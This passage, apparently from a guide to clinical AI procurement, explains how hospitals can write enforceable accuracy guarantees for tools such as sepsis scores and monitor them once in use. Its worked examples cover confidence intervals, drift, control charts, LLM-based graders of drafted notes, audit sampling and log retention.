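Vendors' objections to guarantees are strongest when the guarantee covers results. A vendor can ensure that an alert reaches the nurse within five minutes of an abnormal result, but it doesn't control whether the nurse is free to respond or how long the pharmacy takes. A hospital that wants a guarantee on the wait for antibiotics will have to promise something in return, perhaps that nurses will answer 80% of alerts within 15 minutes. The contract should excuse the vendor only if the hospital's failure caused the shortfall. Otherwise the hospital could lose the whole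 guarantee by missing a software update, as it could under the scanner terms.

### An accuracy clause that can be enforced

*Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* lists "unenforceable performance guarantees" among the reasons that AI purchases in health care fail. An enforceable clause has to settle in advance most of what the buyer and vendor might later dispute. The figures below are examples for a sepsis score.

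| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of sepsis patients flagged before staff began treatment, with no more than six false alarms for each real case |
| Patient group | Adults on the two wards that use the score, excluding patients who arrived with sepsis |
| Reference standard | Two clinicians apply a named definition of sepsis to the chart without seeing the score, and a third settles disagreements |
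| Who measures | The hospital, with an agreed outside reviewer for disputes |
| Period | Every quarter for investigations, every year for fee credits |
| Minimum cases | 50 in a quarter, 200 in a year |
| Threshold | Investigation at 85% or lower in a quarter; breach if the whole 95% confidence interval for the year is below 90% |
| Time to repair | 30 days to find the cause and another 60 to fix it and pass a retest |
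| Fee credit | 20% of the year's fee, rising to 50% if the repair fails |
| Suspending or leaving | The hospital may switch the product off at once and stop paying while it is off; it may leave with a refund of unused fees if the repair fails |

The limit on false alarms stops the vendor from meeting its promised sensitivity by lowering the cut-off. The score in the earlier example flagged 160 real cases and 980 false ones. Lowering the cut-off might raise sensitivity from 80% to 90% but reduce specificity from 90% to 80%. The score would then flag 180 real cases and 1,960 false ones, or almost 11 false alarms for each real case.

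The measure counts only alerts that came before treatment, because including later scores made the Epic Sepsis Model look more accurate than it was. The clinicians must also check patients who triggered no alert.

Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally thought that hospitals and vendors should share responsibility for monitoring, and several thought that hospitals should have most of it. One said that vendors shouldn't be left to "mark their own homework". But a hospital that grades the vendor also has an interest in the result, because it gets a discount if the vendor fails. The result is harder to challenge if the reviewers can't see the score and the vendor can inspect disputed cases.

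A model can perform well overall but poorly for one group of patients. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* suggests that vendors warrant that they have validated the model on diverse data and will run regular bias audits. A local performance threshold for each group is often impractical. If a group accounts for six of the 60 sepsis cases in a quarter, one missed patient lowers the model's measured sensitivity for that group by 17 percentage points. For small groups, the contract can require the vendor to report pooled results from all its customers.

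### When 51 out of 60 does not prove a breach

Suppose the vendor promises 90% sensitivity, and in one quarter the score flags 51 of 60 patients with sepsis. That is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 92%. Since the interval includes 90%, the result doesn't prove that the vendor broke its promise. A product with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would do this badly or worse in about one quarter in seven.

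The table shows how often four possible rules would be triggered, depending on the product's true sensitivity.

| Rule | True sensitivity 90% | True sensitivity 85% | True sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 or fewer of 60 flagged in a quarter (any result below 90%) | 39% | 82% | 97% |
| 51 or fewer of 60 flagged in a quarter (85% or lower) | 14% | 56% | 87% |
| 49 or fewer of 60 flagged in a quarter (whole interval below 90%) | 3% | 28% | 68% |
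| 206 or fewer of 240 flagged in a year (whole interval below 90%) | 2% | 67% | 99% |

If the hospital earned a credit for every quarter in which measured sensitivity fell below 90%, the vendor would pay in about two quarters out of five even when its product met the guarantee. It would probably refuse the clause or raise its price. Requiring a single quarter's data to prove a shortfall protects the vendor, but the vendor of a product with a true sensitivity of 85% would then owe no credit almost three times out of four.

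Pooling results across quarters gives a fairer basis for fee credits. If the score flagged 51 of 60 patients in each of four quarters, the total would be 204 of 240, with an interval of about 80% to 89%. Because that interval is entirely below 90%, the hospital could show a breach. But it would have waited a year, during which the score missed 36 patients instead of the 24 expected at 90% sensitivity. The hospital should check the pooled figure for credits only once a year, because checking a running total every quarter makes it more likely that an apparent breach will arise by chance.

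**A joint investigation** can start sooner because it doesn't require proof. Under the 85% trigger in the example clause, a result of 51 of 60 would oblige both sides to look for a cause, such as a failed data feed or an unannounced update. Neither side pays anything at this stage. Even if the product is as good as promised, this trigger will cause a false alarm about once every seven quarters. Staff can still switch the product off at any time if they think patients are in danger.

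A planted test set can show within days whether the software misses too many cases. The hospital collects, say, 300 records of past patients with confirmed sepsis and regularly runs them through the software in a test environment. If the software flags 255, the confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 80% to 89%, and one run is enough to show a shortfall. The hospital should keep the cases from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the product to them, and add patients without sepsis to check for false alarms. Because the records never change, the test can't detect changes in the patient population or faults in the live data feed. It is most useful for comparing one version of a model with the next.

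In smaller hospitals, even a full year of data may be too little to show whether a product meets its guarantee. If a hospital has 40 sepsis cases a year and the product flags 34 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 71% to 93%. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that a small community hospital is more likely to buy off-the-shelf products and trust the vendor's assurances. Several small hospitals could sign the same clause and pool their cases, with a separate investigation trigger for each hospital.

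Fee credits are rarely worth much. If the product costs $100,000 a year, a 20% credit is $20,000. If two clinicians each spend 20 minutes per patient reviewing the charts of 60 sepsis patients a quarter, the review takes 160 hours a year and costs $16,000 at $100 an hour, not counting the search for missed cases. The right to stop using and paying for the product is worth more, so the hospital should make sure credits are not its only remedy.

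According to Stanford HAI, Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who warned of scope creep, thinks hospitals are in a strong position to ask for such terms because many vendors want to sell, often in exchange for patient data. She advises hospitals to use the contract to override disclaimers that shift liability onto them. A large academic center probably has more bargaining power than a 50-bed hospital.

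### Notice, retesting and the right to wait

An annual accuracy measure is hard to interpret if the vendor replaces the model every two months. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that vendors give 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches. The vendor would supply release notes, install each update in the hospital's test environment first and help restore the old version if the new one caused problems. The hospital could delay or reject an update that failed its tests.

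Thirty days of live data at the example hospital would include only about 20 sepsis cases, too few to judge a new version. But staff could run the 300-patient test set through both versions within the notice period. If the new version missed 20 patients whom the old one flagged, and flagged only five whom the old one missed, the hospital would have good reason to reject it before it affected any patients.

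The contract also has to define which changes are significant. Epstein Becker Green recommends that customers have the right to approve "significant" changes to an algorithm. For clinical AI, these should include a new or retrained model, a different cut-off and, for products built on a language model, rewritten instructions. Philips could change how it provided its AI platform as long as the service remained "substantially comparable or superior". A contract for a diagnostic model would need to define how to measure that, since a new version could have all the same features and find fewer cancers.

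Some AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A hospital with such a device still needs notice of changes, because the FDA hasn't tested the new version on that hospital's patients.

A vendor can't support every old version forever. Each one needs its own security fixes, and the company that makes the underlying language model may retire that model. A reasonable compromise would let the hospital stay on its current version for six months after an update, with security fixes included. The hospital's lawyers should also check whether this right conflicts with other clauses. Under terms like those for Philips' equipment in 2025, a hospital that held back an update to test it could lose its uptime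 guarantee.

Vendors can also introduce AI under a contract that never mentions it. The law firm Buchalter (2026) advises providers to check where their existing technology agreements let vendors do this without oversight. Providers can seek an amendment that requires the vendor to deliver any new AI function switched off.

### Logs, audits and patient data

To enforce any of these terms, the hospital needs to receive a record of each output, with the time, the model version, the data the model used and what the user did next. The records should be in a format the hospital's analysts can open without the vendor's help. Without the version number, they can't tell whether a drop in accuracy began with an update.

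*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends contractual access to version histories, audit logs and results for patient subgroups, as well as audits by qualified independent reviewers. These measures don't necessarily require access to the source code, so vendors should find them easier to accept.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clause lets the hospital or an outside auditor inspect the vendor's facilities, systems and data handling on 30 days' notice, and gives the vendor 30 days to correct any deficiencies. For the riskiest products, it also requires an annual SOC 2 report, which is an independent audit of a company's data controls. The report helps in assessing security but doesn't show whether the product correctly identifies sick patients, so the audit clause should mention clinical performance too.

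Vendors have commercial reasons to want patient data. *AI Contracts in Health Care*, the law firm Foley & Lardner's advice to AI companies, describes data rights as foundational to a company's valuation. In the TermScout figures, 92% of AI contracts claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needed, compared with 63% in the wider market. Some contracts let vendors keep patient data after the contract ends, or use it without restriction once they have removed patients' identities, according to Medical Economics (2026). Combining that data with other sources may still reveal who the patients are.

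A hospital can prohibit these uses. Morgan Lewis suggests extending the limits beyond patient records to de-identified data, text that staff type in, the product's outputs and usage data. Alternatively, the hospital can sell permission for them. Two radiologists in the interview study thought it would be fair for vendors to compensate hospitals for monitoring results, for example with a discount. A hospital that makes such a deal should state exactly which data the vendor may use, for what purpose and until when.

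A ban on using the hospital's data can prevent the vendor from monitoring its model. One of the Council's sample clauses forbids the vendor to use the data to train, validate or improve any model without written consent. Another requires the vendor to continuously monitor the model's performance for drift and regularly revalidate it. The vendor needs the hospital's data to do that on the hospital's own patients, so the hospital should consent in writing to that use while still forbidding training.

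The Council's drift clause also suggests that the vendor report a drop in accuracy within 48 hours. But the vendor can't calculate sensitivity until the hospital tells it which patients had sepsis, and with 60 cases a quarter, a drop may take months to confirm. The clause should also name changes that the vendor can see for itself and report quickly, such as a sudden fall in the number of alerts or laboratory results that have stopped arriving.

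### Subcontractors and leaving

A vendor's ability to keep its promises depends on its suppliers. If the company that supplies the language model for a note-drafting tool can change the model without warning, the vendor can't give the hospital 30 days' notice. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of consumer generative AI services, found that all of them reserved the right to change the service without prior notice and that none offered quality assurances. Vendors usually buy these models under business terms, which may be better, so a hospital should ask how much notice its vendor gets.

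The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample language for privacy agreements extends the hospital's restrictions on patient data to every subcontractor that handles it, including cloud companies and model makers. Subcontractors should also have to give notice of changes, keep logs and cooperate with audits. Foley & Lardner's *5 Key Contracting Considerations for Digital Health Companies Working with AI Vendors* warns about vendors that resell or embed other companies' AI without knowing enough about it. The vendor should be able to explain or audit any such tool that handles sensitive data.

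When a hospital uses several suppliers, each can blame the others for a fault. On Philips' AI platform, a scan passes from the hospital's archive through a partner company's system to a third company's AI product. Philips agreed to troubleshoot the connection between its archive and the partner, but took no responsibility for faults in the AI products or for general downtime at the partner. If results stop arriving, the radiology department may have to call several companies. A hospital buying through a platform should require one of the companies to find the fault, regardless of which company caused it.

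Leaving a vendor takes longer than most notice periods. In the earlier example, the silent trial of a new product alone took 14 weeks. Philips could end the AI platform with 180 days' notice and a refund of prepaid fees. The Council recommends at least 12 to 18 months' notice. It also suggests that the vendor return the hospital's data in a usable format within 30 days of the contract ending, certify that it has destroyed its own copies, and provide up to 40 hours of help with the move.

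*Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* points out that data a vendor has already used for training may be impossible to get back. This is another reason to settle training rights before signing. The hospital should also watch for automatic renewal, because its contract could renew for another year while the hospital is still comparing replacements.

### What the fee rewards

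The way a hospital pays can encourage good performance or undermine it.

| Type of fee | The vendor earns more when | The hospital gets better value when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual fee | The hospital renews or expands the contract | Staff use the product more |
| Fee per use | Staff use the product more, whether or not it helps | Staff use it only where it helps |
| Fee tied to results | The measured result improves, by whatever means | The result reflects a real benefit to patients or staff |

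With a fixed fee, the hospital bears the risk that nobody uses the product. Suppose, using invented prices, that a health system has 200,000 visits a year and can buy a note drafter for $240,000 a year or $1.50 a note. If clinicians use it for 60,000 notes, the fixed fee comes to $4 a note, while paying per note costs $90,000. If they use it for every visit, the fixed fee comes to $1.20 a note, while paying per note costs $300,000. Philips charged its AI platform fee annually in advance, regardless of how much the hospital used the AI products. A fixed fee makes the hospital's costs predictable, but it gives the vendor little financial reason to improve the product until renewal approaches.

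Per-use fees protect a hospital whose clinicians turn out not to like the product, but the contract needs to define "use". At the New York health system where clinicians used 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them, a fee of ten cents per draft would have come to about 52 cents per draft used. However, no fee should depend on how often reviewers accept the AI's output. Paying only for the drafts clinicians send would be worse than paying for unused ones, because the vendor would earn more whenever a clinician accepted a draft. It might then make drafts easier to send and harder to reject, which is the opposite of what a good review step needs.

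Fees tied to results give the vendor a reason to help with training and to fix problems on the ward. They also give it a reason to improve the measured result in ways the hospital wouldn't want. A vendor paid for faster antibiotic treatment could lower the alert threshold, and more patients without sepsis would then get antibiotics they didn't need. Vendors in the Medicare pilot described earlier can gain even from an incorrect denial, because they share in the savings. It is also hard to prove that the product caused an improvement, and both sides have a financial interest in the answer.

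For a sepsis score, a hospital could pay 80% of the fee regardless and make the remaining 20% depend on whether the vendor meets its availability and accuracy guarantees. The vendor could then lose part of its fee if the product got worse, but would earn nothing extra from more alerts. The hospital can consider how long patients wait for antibiotics when it decides whether to renew the contract.

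## Monitoring and auditing a product in use

A contract can entitle a hospital to a repair or a fee credit if a product gets worse, but someone has to notice the decline first. *Monitoring* is routine measurement by the people running the product to detect such a decline. An *audit* is a periodic check by someone independent of the product's daily use.

A monitoring plan must specify what happens when a measure changes. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care does this. Staff check whether each product is running properly, whether its output is still accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. For every measure, the plan gives a review date, the name of the person who must act on a change, and what they should do.

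### What to watch and how soon each signal arrives

For a sepsis score, the signals might arrive in this order:

| What to watch | Example | When a problem becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with a current lactate result (a blood test used in sepsis) | Hours |
| Outputs | Alerts per 100 patients | A day or two |
| Reviewer behavior | Share of alerts nurses reject, and how fast they respond | One or two weeks |
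| Accuracy | Share of confirmed sepsis patients flagged before treatment | Several months |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths from sepsis | A year or more |
| Differences between patient groups | Sensitivity in patients over and under 80 | A year or more |

The earliest signals are the least conclusive. A drop in lactate results doesn't prove that the score has missed anyone, but it is a good reason to phone the laboratory that day. Deaths matter most, but many things besides the software affect them. If 48 of a hospital's 240 sepsis patients die in a typical year, chance alone could bring the number of deaths in a given year anywhere from about 36 to 60.

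A common way to measure a change in inputs is the *population stability index*. Staff divide patients into bands, such as age groups, and compare each band's current share with its share when the hospital tested the product:

index = sum over all bands of (current share − old share) × ln(current share ÷ old share)

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives a population stability index of 0.25 as an example of a level that could trigger an alert. If the share of patients with missing lactate results rises from 10% to 40%, the index is 0.54, which would trigger one. But if the share of patients over 75 doubles from 20% to 40%, while the share under 50 falls from 30% to 15% and the rest from 50% to 45%, the index is just under 0.25 and would not trigger an alert. A hospital should therefore set tighter limits for the inputs that matter most to the model.

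The same paper suggests an alert when accuracy differs by more than 10% between patient groups. The alert works badly for small groups. If two groups each have 30 sepsis patients a year and the product's true sensitivity is 85% in both, the measured sensitivities will still differ by more than 10 percentage points about one year in five.

*Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends checking accuracy by demographic group every month, but a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month has too few for a monthly comparison. Staff can instead measure accuracy by group using data combined from several years or several hospitals. In the meantime, they can compare the faster signals by group and may find, for example, that the score often lacks blood results for patients who arrive from one clinic. In the United States, a federal nondiscrimination rule requires health systems to identify and reduce discrimination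 in their use of decision-support tools.

### Why performance drifts

A hospital's mix of patients can change while a model is in use. If the hospital opens a cancer ward, for example, its sepsis model will be used on people whose chemotherapy has lowered their white blood cell counts. A model trained on few such patients may misinterpret those counts. *Evaluation and Monitoring* calls this change in the patient mix covariate drift.

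The disease can change too, so that the same inputs no longer predict the same outcome. This is called concept drift. COVID-19 caused it in 2020, when many clinical models were used with patients, treatments and records unlike those in their training data. Bacteria also change, and *From surveillance to intelligence*, a review of machine learning for antibiotic resistance, cites a laboratory classifier whose accuracy declined over 18 months without retraining.

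Changes in clinical practice affect any model that uses doctors' behavior as a predictor. For example, a sepsis score might rise when a doctor orders a lactate test, because doctors tend to order it when they are worried. If the emergency department starts ordering the test for everyone with a fever, an order no longer indicates worry, and false alarms increase.

Changes in equipment and data feeds can also make a product perform worse. An image reader can get worse after a hospital buys a new scanner or changes its scanning protocol or image reconstruction method, according to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*. Small software changes can also have large effects. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, report that at UW Health in Wisconsin, the accuracy of diagnosis coding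 in documentation produced with an ambient scribe fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. The hospital's monitoring detected the fall, and staff redesigned the template and retrained users.

A vendor's update can also cause drift. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that updates may reset security settings to their defaults, so staff should check those settings immediately afterward. They should also check the alert cut-off. If an update restores the vendor's default on a ward that had chosen a higher cut-off, nurses may see twice as many alerts the next morning.

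An update can make a model more accurate but less safe to use with a reviewer, which Amoei and colleagues call complementarity drift. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong on 75 of 1,000 cases, and the clinician would also have been wrong on 15 of those. Suppose a new version is wrong on only 60 cases, but the clinician would also be wrong on 40 of them. Accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94%, but the number of errors the clinician is likely to miss rises from 15 to 40. To detect this, a hospital has to repeat the comparison between unaided clinicians and the AI after a major update.

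### Reading a control chart

A *control chart* plots a measure over time between two limits that chance alone rarely crosses. Hospitals used the method long before they bought AI. *Implementing a Novel Quality Improvement-Based Approach to Data Quality Monitoring and Enhancement* describes its use in a registry of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, with limits three standard deviations either side of the center line. For a percentage such as the override rate, the limits are

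*p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the usual rate and *n* is the number of cases in each period. If reviewers usually override 12% of outputs and see 400 cases a week, one standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points, and the limits are about 7% and 17%. The weeks below are invented.

| Week | Overrides out of 400 | Rate | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 12.8% | Ordinary variation |
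| 2 | 44 | 11.0% | Ordinary variation |
| 3 | 61 | 15.3% | Ordinary variation |
| 4 | 70 | 17.5% | Above the upper limit |
| 12 | 26 | 6.5% | Below the lower limit |

Without the chart, a manager might have called a meeting about week 3 instead of waiting until week 4. If nothing has changed, a weekly figure will fall outside the limits by chance only about once in seven years.

An override rate above 17% suggests that the model has got worse, and the first things to check are the data feeds and the vendor's release log. But *Evaluation and Monitoring* notes that users may also override accurate output because the workflow presents it badly. Two clinicians can determine the cause by judging a sample of the overridden cases without knowing what the AI or the reviewer decided. If most of the overrides were right, the problem is the model.

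An override rate below 7% is easier to ignore because it looks like good news, but it may mean that reviewers have stopped checking the model's output rather than that the model has improved.

| What to check | If the model has improved | If reviewers have stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in an independently reviewed sample | Fewer than before | About as many as before |
| Vendor's release log | Probably a new version | Perhaps no change |
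| Time reviewers spend on each output | Much the same | Shorter |
| Share of planted test errors caught | Much the same | Lower |
| Which reviewers override less | Nearly all of them | Perhaps a few people or busy shifts |

The most important check is the independent sample, in which clinicians who don't normally review the product check random outputs. Suppose 15% of outputs contained an error when the override rate was 12%, so reviewers caught at most 80% of the errors. The override rate then drops to 5%, either because the model has improved or because reviewers are missing more errors. If the clinicians find 12 errors in 200 outputs (6%), reviewers could still be catching up to 83%, and the model has probably improved. If they find 30 (15%), reviewers are catching at most a third. The 95% confidence intervals for these results, about 4% to 10% and 11% to 21%, don't overlap, so 200 outputs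 are enough to tell the two explanations apart, though both can be partly true.

A single week's figure often misses small changes. If the true override rate rose from 12% to 15%, only about one weekly result in seven would cross the upper limit. A common additional rule is to investigate when eight weekly results in a row fall on the same side of the center line, which would often detect this rise within about two months.

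The limits also widen when there are fewer cases, to about 2% and 22% with 100 cases a week instead of 400. The formula assumes that cases are independent, which isn't quite true when one strict reviewer works every other week. Staff should set the center line from a stable period and leave it there until they understand why the rate has moved. If they recalculate the center line every week, the limits will shift with a slow decline.

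### When confirmed diagnoses mislead

Accuracy measures compare the software's output with the patient's eventual diagnosis, which may come late. A cancer missed on a mammogram may not be found until the next screening round, a year or more later. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for statistical tests that can detect a decline in accuracy from as few confirmed cases as possible. A hospital can also have a second radiologist read a sample of scans instead of waiting for missed cancers to appear.

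The information may also exist only for patients whom the software flagged. In the first example, the score flagged 160 of the 200 patients with the condition. Suppose everyone flagged gets a confirmatory test, but doctors diagnose only ten of the 40 it missed. The hospital then knows of 170 patients with the condition, and the software appears to have found 94% of them instead of 80%.

To correct this, staff can test a random tenth of the 8,860 unflagged patients. They would expect to find about four with the condition, which suggests that the software missed about 40 in all. The estimate is rough, since four cases in the sample are consistent with 11 to 102 missed patients, or a sensitivity between 61% and 94%. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where missed patients are more likely, gives a better estimate if staff adjust for the uneven sampling. If the test is invasive, they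 should follow the unflagged patients' records instead.

An AI product can also influence the diagnosis used to check it. If the product marks a shadow as pneumonia and the radiologist accepts this, the recorded diagnosis will be pneumonia and will seem to confirm that the AI was right. The clinicians who establish the correct diagnosis should therefore not see the AI's output.

An effective warning also makes a score look less accurate than it is, because staff prevent some of the events it predicts. Suppose the same score correctly predicts 160 emergency transfers to intensive care, and nurses who respond to its alerts prevent half of them. The records will then show 80 transfers among the 1,140 flagged patients and 40 among the others.

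| | If nobody had acted | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers among flagged patients | 160 | 80 |
| Transfers among other patients | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 14% | 7% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

When nurses act on the software's warnings and rescue patients, its predictions can seem to have become less accurate. If the vendor retrained the model on these patients' records, it would learn that they had never been in danger. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) treats this problem, which statisticians call performativity, as a question of cause and effect.

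The silent trial's results are useful here because nobody acted on its scores. Staff can also compare patients just above the cut-off with patients just below it. The two groups are about equally sick, but only the first triggers alerts. If 4% of the first group and 6% of the second needed intensive care, the alerts may have prevented about a third of the first group's transfers to intensive care. Comparing those rates reliably would take around 1,900 patients in each group, so most hospitals would have to pool their data.

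A hospital could also randomly withhold some alerts, which gives the clearest answer, but this is hard to justify once clinicians believe the alerts save lives. Randomizing is easier to justify when the hospital first introduces the product, because it can choose at random which wards get it first.

### Products that write text

A drafting tool's logs can record how many notes it wrote but not whether they were accurate. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) notes that studies of ambient scribes have focused on efficiency and clinicians' experience rather than note quality. Its own evaluation of an agent built into the health record combined scoring against a written rubric with live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking.

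A hospital should have experts check a random sample of notes against the recording and the chart. It can't rely on complaints alone, because a clinician who misses an invented symptom won't report it. If 2% of notes contain a serious error, a sample of 400 would contain about eight. Finding eight would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4% for the error rate. At five minutes a note, the review would take about 33 hours.

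A second language model can grade every note for much less than human review would cost. UW Health used GPT-4o to extract diagnosis codes from AI-written notes, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. Its staff tested the model's accuracy on the ten most common diagnoses, so the results don't show how well it would identify a rare disease.

Staff have to check the grader's scores against human judgment. At Grow Therapy, the mental health company described earlier, clinicians wrote the scoring rubric. Scult and colleagues report that the company then compared the grader's scores with human ratings of sampled conversations and recalibrated the grader when reviewers found problems.

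Simple agreement with clinicians is a bad test, because if 2% of notes contain a serious error, a grader that passes every note will agree with them 98% of the time. The hospital needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which it can use to correct the raw count:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 notes a month, 200 of which contain errors, and checks them with a grader that has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The grader will correctly flag 160 of the notes with errors and wrongly flag 490 of the others. It therefore flags 6.5% of all notes, more than three times the true error rate of 2%. Correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity brings the estimate back to 2%.

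But the correction is sensitive to small changes in the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 94%, the same 6.5% would mean an error rate of only 0.7%, and if it were 96%, the rate would be 3.3%. So a grader is better for choosing which notes clinicians should read and for spotting sudden changes, while the random sample gives a more reliable estimate of the error rate.

Clinicians who check the grader should rate the notes before seeing its scores. Two of them should rate the same notes, because a grader can't be expected to agree with clinicians more closely than they agree with each other. The grader needs the transcript and the chart, or it will miss omissions just as a person reading only the note would. A grader from a different company than the drafting tool's is safer, although different models can still miss the same errors.

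The grader can drift too. Staff can keep 300 notes that clinicians have already rated and run them through the grader whenever its version changes. If the reported error rate jumps in the week of a grader update, this test will show whether the jump came from the grader or from the notes being monitored.

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method for images. A group of other models signals in real time when confidence in the main product's result is low. Like the flags described earlier, this method could miss a case that all the models get wrong.

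### What an auditor samples

The people who monitor a product may have chosen it, and they get used to its faults. An auditor should therefore come from outside the department that uses it, such as from the hospital's quality office or another hospital. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a full reassessment at set intervals, such as once a year or at contract renewal. The reassessment covers the product's performance, the vendor's security, and whether the product still suits its purpose and risk level. Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after any material version change or safety signal.

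An auditor of the sepsis score could take:

- 50 alerts that nurses acted on and 50 that they rejected
- every patient with confirmed sepsis who triggered no alert
- cases from the month before and the month after each update
- all complaints and incident reports about the product
- every occasion in the year when a monitoring measure crossed its limit

The last group of checks tests the monitoring itself. If the override rate crossed its limit four times and nobody recorded a response, no one is acting on what the dashboard shows. The auditor should recalculate a few reported figures from the raw logs and check whether staff use the product only as the hospital approved it. For example, staff in the maternity unit may be using a score approved only for two adult wards.

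An audit can miss rare errors. If the auditor reads 100 cases and finds no serious error, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Choosing the riskiest cases makes finding a problem more likely, but the auditor can't report the error rate in those cases as the product's overall rate.

A hospital needs a plan for what to do when an audit or monitoring reveals a problem. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes an imaging platform in which a product that breaches the performance limits goes back to silent testing. If the problem persists, staff restore the earlier version.

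### Reconstructing what the system showed

An auditor may have to find out what a clinician saw at a particular moment months earlier. The current chart is unreliable evidence of this because staff add and correct entries later. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording inputs, outputs, system states and errors in searchable form, with timestamps from a common clock. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, which concerns trial sites, also recommends an audit trail complete enough to reconstruct each decision that AI influenced.

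Suppose a patient developed sepsis at 2:10 one morning in March, and her family asks why nobody came until 2:50. The chart lists a high lactate result at 1:30, so it looks as if the software failed. The auditor would work through the records in this order:

1. Find the version of the model and the alert cut-off in use that night. The cut-off was 60.
2. Retrieve the scores as the software displayed them. The patient scored 48 at 2:10 and 63 at 2:45.
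3. Find out when each input reached the software. The laboratory drew the blood at 1:30, but the result arrived at 2:40.
4. Run the archived version on the inputs available at each time, to confirm that it gives the same scores.
5. Check when the alert reached a nurse and what she did. She opened it at 2:46 and was at the bedside by 2:50.

In this example, the software and the nurse both did what the hospital expected, and the delay was in the laboratory feed. Without the arrival time in step 3, the hospital might have blamed the software or the nurse.

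Step 4 may be impossible with a language model, because the model can produce different text each time and its maker may have retired it. The hospital should therefore save the model's exact draft as well as the version the clinician signed. For an ambient scribe, the auditor also needs the recording or transcript.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a hospital must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that the hospital controls them. Article 19 sets the same minimum for vendors. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the period. For AI medical devices, these duties begin in August 2028, along with the oversight duties described earlier.

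Six months of logs is too little for many audits. By the time of an annual audit, half of the year's logs would be gone, and a cancer missed in January might not appear until the following year. Hospitals should keep the logs for as long as they keep the medical record, if the law allows. Recordings are more sensitive and take up more space, so a hospital could keep a random sample until the next audit and delete the rest sooner.

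### How many hospitals monitor, and who does it

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey on information technology. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% answered "don't know".

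The survey doesn't show how thorough that work was, and a single check after launch could count. Interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that much of it was basic. Most institutions used ad hoc methods. One informatics chief at a large academic center said that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was checking each model at least once a year.

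Richer hospitals probably do more local testing of AI models. In 2023 data, hospitals were more likely to do this testing if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025).

Sharing responsibility among many people can leave nobody in charge. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Two-thirds named a dedicated committee, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some organizations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinician who knows the patients, a data scientist who can interpret the figures and an IT specialist who runs the system. One of the three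 should still be assigned to act on a bad result and have the power to suspend the product.

Vendors can see things that a single hospital can't, such as a fall in alerts across all their customers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns drift and system stability to the developer, and the safety of the clinical workflow to the hospital. Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes post-market monitoring the vendor's duty, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing the tasks explicitly at purchase. But hospitals can't assume that vendors have a monitoring plan. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release.

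A registry collects results from many hospitals. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which monitors how imaging products perform in real use. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes it alongside ARCH-AI, the college's quality program for imaging AI. If accuracy drops at every hospital in the same week, the likely cause is a vendor update. If it drops at only one, staff there should check their own scanners and data feeds. Each hospital still needs someone to investigate the cause, because a registry can't do that.

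### What monitoring costs

Published figures on audit costs are scarce. Scientific American reported that auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. At $100 an hour, that would be about $5,750 a model. The delay may matter more than the money, since a vendor could release several versions in ten months.

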